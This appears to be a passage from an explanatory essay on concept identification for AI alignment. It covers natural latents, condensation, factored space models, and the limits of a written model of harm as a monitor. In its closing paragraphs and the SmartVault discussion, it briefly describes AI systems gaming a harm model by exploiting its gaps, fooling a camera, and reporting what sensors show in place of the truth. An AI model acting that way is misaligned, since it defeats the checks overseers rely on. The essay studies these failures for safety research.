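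Their argument assumes that once it becomes unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy, something has already gone wrong. This is plausible for life and death, but harm is already unclear in ordinary hospitals. People who know every fact about a life-saving operation performed despite the patient's refusal can still disagree about whether it harmed her. Restricting the reporter to clear cases would exclude many of the cases where someone would want a model of harm.

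The modeller can at least show the limit by adding "no verdict" as a possible output. She could assign it to any case where the patient's body or mind has changed in a way none of her test stories included. The rule would still miss changes she doesn't know how to describe.

### Deriving the variables instead of writing them

With a written model, researchers choose the variables, such as consent and injury, and then look for them in the AI. Choosing them in advance assumes part of the answer if the question is how the AI's own model divides up the world. Some researchers therefore try to derive the variables from the structure of the data, and to prove that anyone who models the data well must arrive at the same ones.

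#### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Each agent explains the connection between the observations with a latent variable, which is a quantity that an agent infers instead of observing directly. Alice's latent $\Lambda$ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once Alice knows $\Lambda$, learning $X_1$ tells her nothing more about $X_2$.
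- **Redundancy.** $X_1$ alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$, and so is $X_2$ alone.

The temperature of a gas comes close. Two well-separated portions of the gas give almost the same temperature, and once we know the temperature, we can learn almost nothing about the molecules in one portion from those in the other.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that if Bob's latent also satisfies mediation, Alice can be sure that hers is a function of his if and only if hers is natural. If it is natural, both observations contain it, and whatever they share must pass through Bob's latent, so Bob's latent determines it. Conversely, Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent, because once $X_1$ is known, $X_2$ gives no further information about it. A variable that is a function of every latent Bob might use must therefore be a function of $X_1$ alone and, by the same argument, of $X_2$ alone.

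Real variables usually meet the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the error in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, and prove that

$$H(\Lambda \mid \Lambda_B) \le \varepsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$$

The left side is the uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains when we know Bob's. On the right, $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ measures how far Bob's latent falls short of mediation, and $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ is the largest uncertainty about Alice's latent that remains when we see only one of the observations.

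To apply this to the vault, suppose that the diamond is equally likely to be there or not. A scale under the pedestal and a camera each report whether it is, and each is wrong independently with the same probability:

| Chance that each sensor is wrong | Uncertainty after one sensor | Limit on uncertainty given Bob's latent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 0.94 bits |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 0.16 bits |
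| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 0.02 bits |

The theorem guarantees almost nothing when sensors are unreliable, since total ignorance about a yes-or-no fact is only 1 bit of uncertainty. When sensors are very reliable, it guarantees a small average error, but that doesn't rule out the human simulator's mistake. Bob may still use "what the camera shows" as his latent. Translating that latent as "the diamond is there" would be wrong once in a thousand times, and those could be exactly the times when someone tampered with the camera.

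The conditions also exclude some concepts that are hard to write down. For the two coins behind the screen, "same coin" isn't a natural latent over the views before and after, because neither view shows whether anyone swapped the coins. It could be one over the reports of two people who watched. Harm isn't a natural latent over the treatments and outcomes in the trial with 50% survival, because the treatments and outcomes don't determine whether there was harm.

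#### Condensation

In 2025 Sam Eisenstat proposed a more general theory called condensation, which allows many latent variables. In *Condensation*, Demski (2025) explains it using the analogy of an information desk where clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions, a clerk fetches every notebook with a matching tag. The aim is to organize the notebooks so that clerks carry as little text as possible.

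Suppose the answers to two questions take three bits each, and one of those bits is the same in both:

| How the clerks store the answers | First question | Second question | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything in one notebook | 5 bits | 5 bits | 5 bits |
| One notebook for each question | 3 bits | 3 bits | 6 bits |
| The shared bit in its own notebook, the rest in two others | 3 bits | 3 bits | 5 bits |

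The last arrangement is best in every column and is the only one that treats the shared information as a separate thing. Eisenstat calls an arrangement perfect if the clerks never fetch more than the minimum, whichever questions they get. The notebooks stand for the latent variables, and the questions stand for what he calls the given variables.

According to *A summary of condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026), a perfect condensation exists only if each given variable alone determines every latent variable that contributes to it, and the latents satisfy certain independence conditions. If two people find perfect condensations of the same given variables, their concepts match in the sense that a latent together with all the broader ones above it is a function of the other person's corresponding group, and vice versa. Gillen and Chiang also show that the agreement between natural latents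 is a special case of this result.

*Elementary condensation*, an introduction from April 2026, summarizes the theory roughly as the claim that there is a right answer about which concepts data contain. That holds only under the theory's conditions, and Demski warns that some data have no perfect condensation, or even an approximately perfect one. The theory also ignores computational limits, so two variables can count as equivalent even if translating between them would take impossibly long.

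Eisenstat has since defined a weaker condition, almost perfect condensation, in *Research directions in condensation* (2026). It limits the number of latents and requires that enough of the relevant given variables together nearly determine each one. He says that the latents of two such models should match one to one if, in each model, different latents contribute to clearly different sets of given variables. Without that separation, a small group of latents in one model determines each latent in the other. He describes these results informally, without proofs. He also wants less artificial examples than his main one, in which the latents are the biases of dice.

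A causal abstraction test would be harder if one latent matched several. To set "consent" in a network, an experimenter would have to change a few of the network's variables together, some of which might also carry information about something else. Eisenstat also suspects that the colours at different points of a visual scene often have no almost perfect condensation. In a picture of a tree, it is hard to separate the tree's overall shape from the shapes of its larger branches. The SmartVault's camera records this kind of visual data. Another recent post, *Relating almost perfect condensation conditions*, tries to connect the new conditions with the original way of scoring notebooks.

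#### Factored space models

Garrabrant, Eisenstat and others introduced factored space models in 2024 to represent variables at different levels of detail. In such a model, each possible state of the world is a combination of independent factors, and every variable is a function of those factors. The same model can therefore include both shade and colour, even though shade determines colour. The main theorem implies that two variables depend on separate factors exactly when they are independent for every choice of the factors' probabilities.

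For example, suppose the factors are two coin tosses. "The first coin is heads" and "the coins match" both depend on the first toss, so they can't be independent for every choice of probabilities. But if both coins are fair, the two variables happen to be independent. Someone could then treat them as the factors and work out the second toss from them, and the probabilities would fit this description as well as the original one.

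#### What these theories still take as given

Each of these theories starts by assuming some division of the world. Wentworth and Lorell require Alice and Bob to agree on how to split what they observe into $X_1$ and $X_2$. Condensation starts from a list of given variables, and Demski acknowledges that dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. He prefers to treat the given variables as questions that interest us.

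That makes the starting assumption much weaker. A physicist who asks about two portions of a gas can arrive at the concept of temperature without having thought of it before. This approach helps less with the concept of harm, because people who disagree about the concept also disagree about which questions matter. Someone who compares the patient's condition with her earlier condition asks different questions from someone who compares it with what it would otherwise have been, and a condensation of one person's questions need not match a condensation of the other's.

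Demski also suggests using a neural network's activity as the given variables, but somebody would still have to compare the result with human concepts, as with the factors that Saulus and colleagues extracted. Shallow Review's survey entry *Natural abstractions* estimates that this line of research has the equivalent of one to ten full-time researchers.

### What a partial model can still do

A partial model can rule out a proposed correspondence. If someone claims that a location represents whether a patient consented, but exchanges at that location give the wrong result in stories that everyone agrees on, the claim is wrong, at least for that alignment map. A researcher can reject the map on this evidence without knowing how it behaves in strange conditions.

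A written model can also replace a disputed question with plainer ones. Any answer to "Was the patient harmed?" depends on a position on baselines and consent. A reporter could instead say whether she agreed to the operation, whether she survived, and whether she would have survived without it. People who disagree about harm could then use the same reporter and apply their own functions to its answers. The AI may still lack a variable that matches one of these questions, or may represent what people would say about it. But the first two questions are nearly as concrete as asking where a diamond is, and the third has a clear answer in some cases, such as when a tumour would have killed her within a week.

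A partial model can serve as a monitor for the kinds of harm its author tested it on. It would miss new kinds, so the absence of a warning wouldn't show that a plan is safe.

Using the model as a target is much riskier. If an AI system searches for plans that the written model rates as harmless, it will favour plans that exploit any difference between the model and the concept. The SmartVault's search favours plans that fool the camera for the same reason. Even if an error in the model affects only a few unusual cases, those may be the cases the system chooses.
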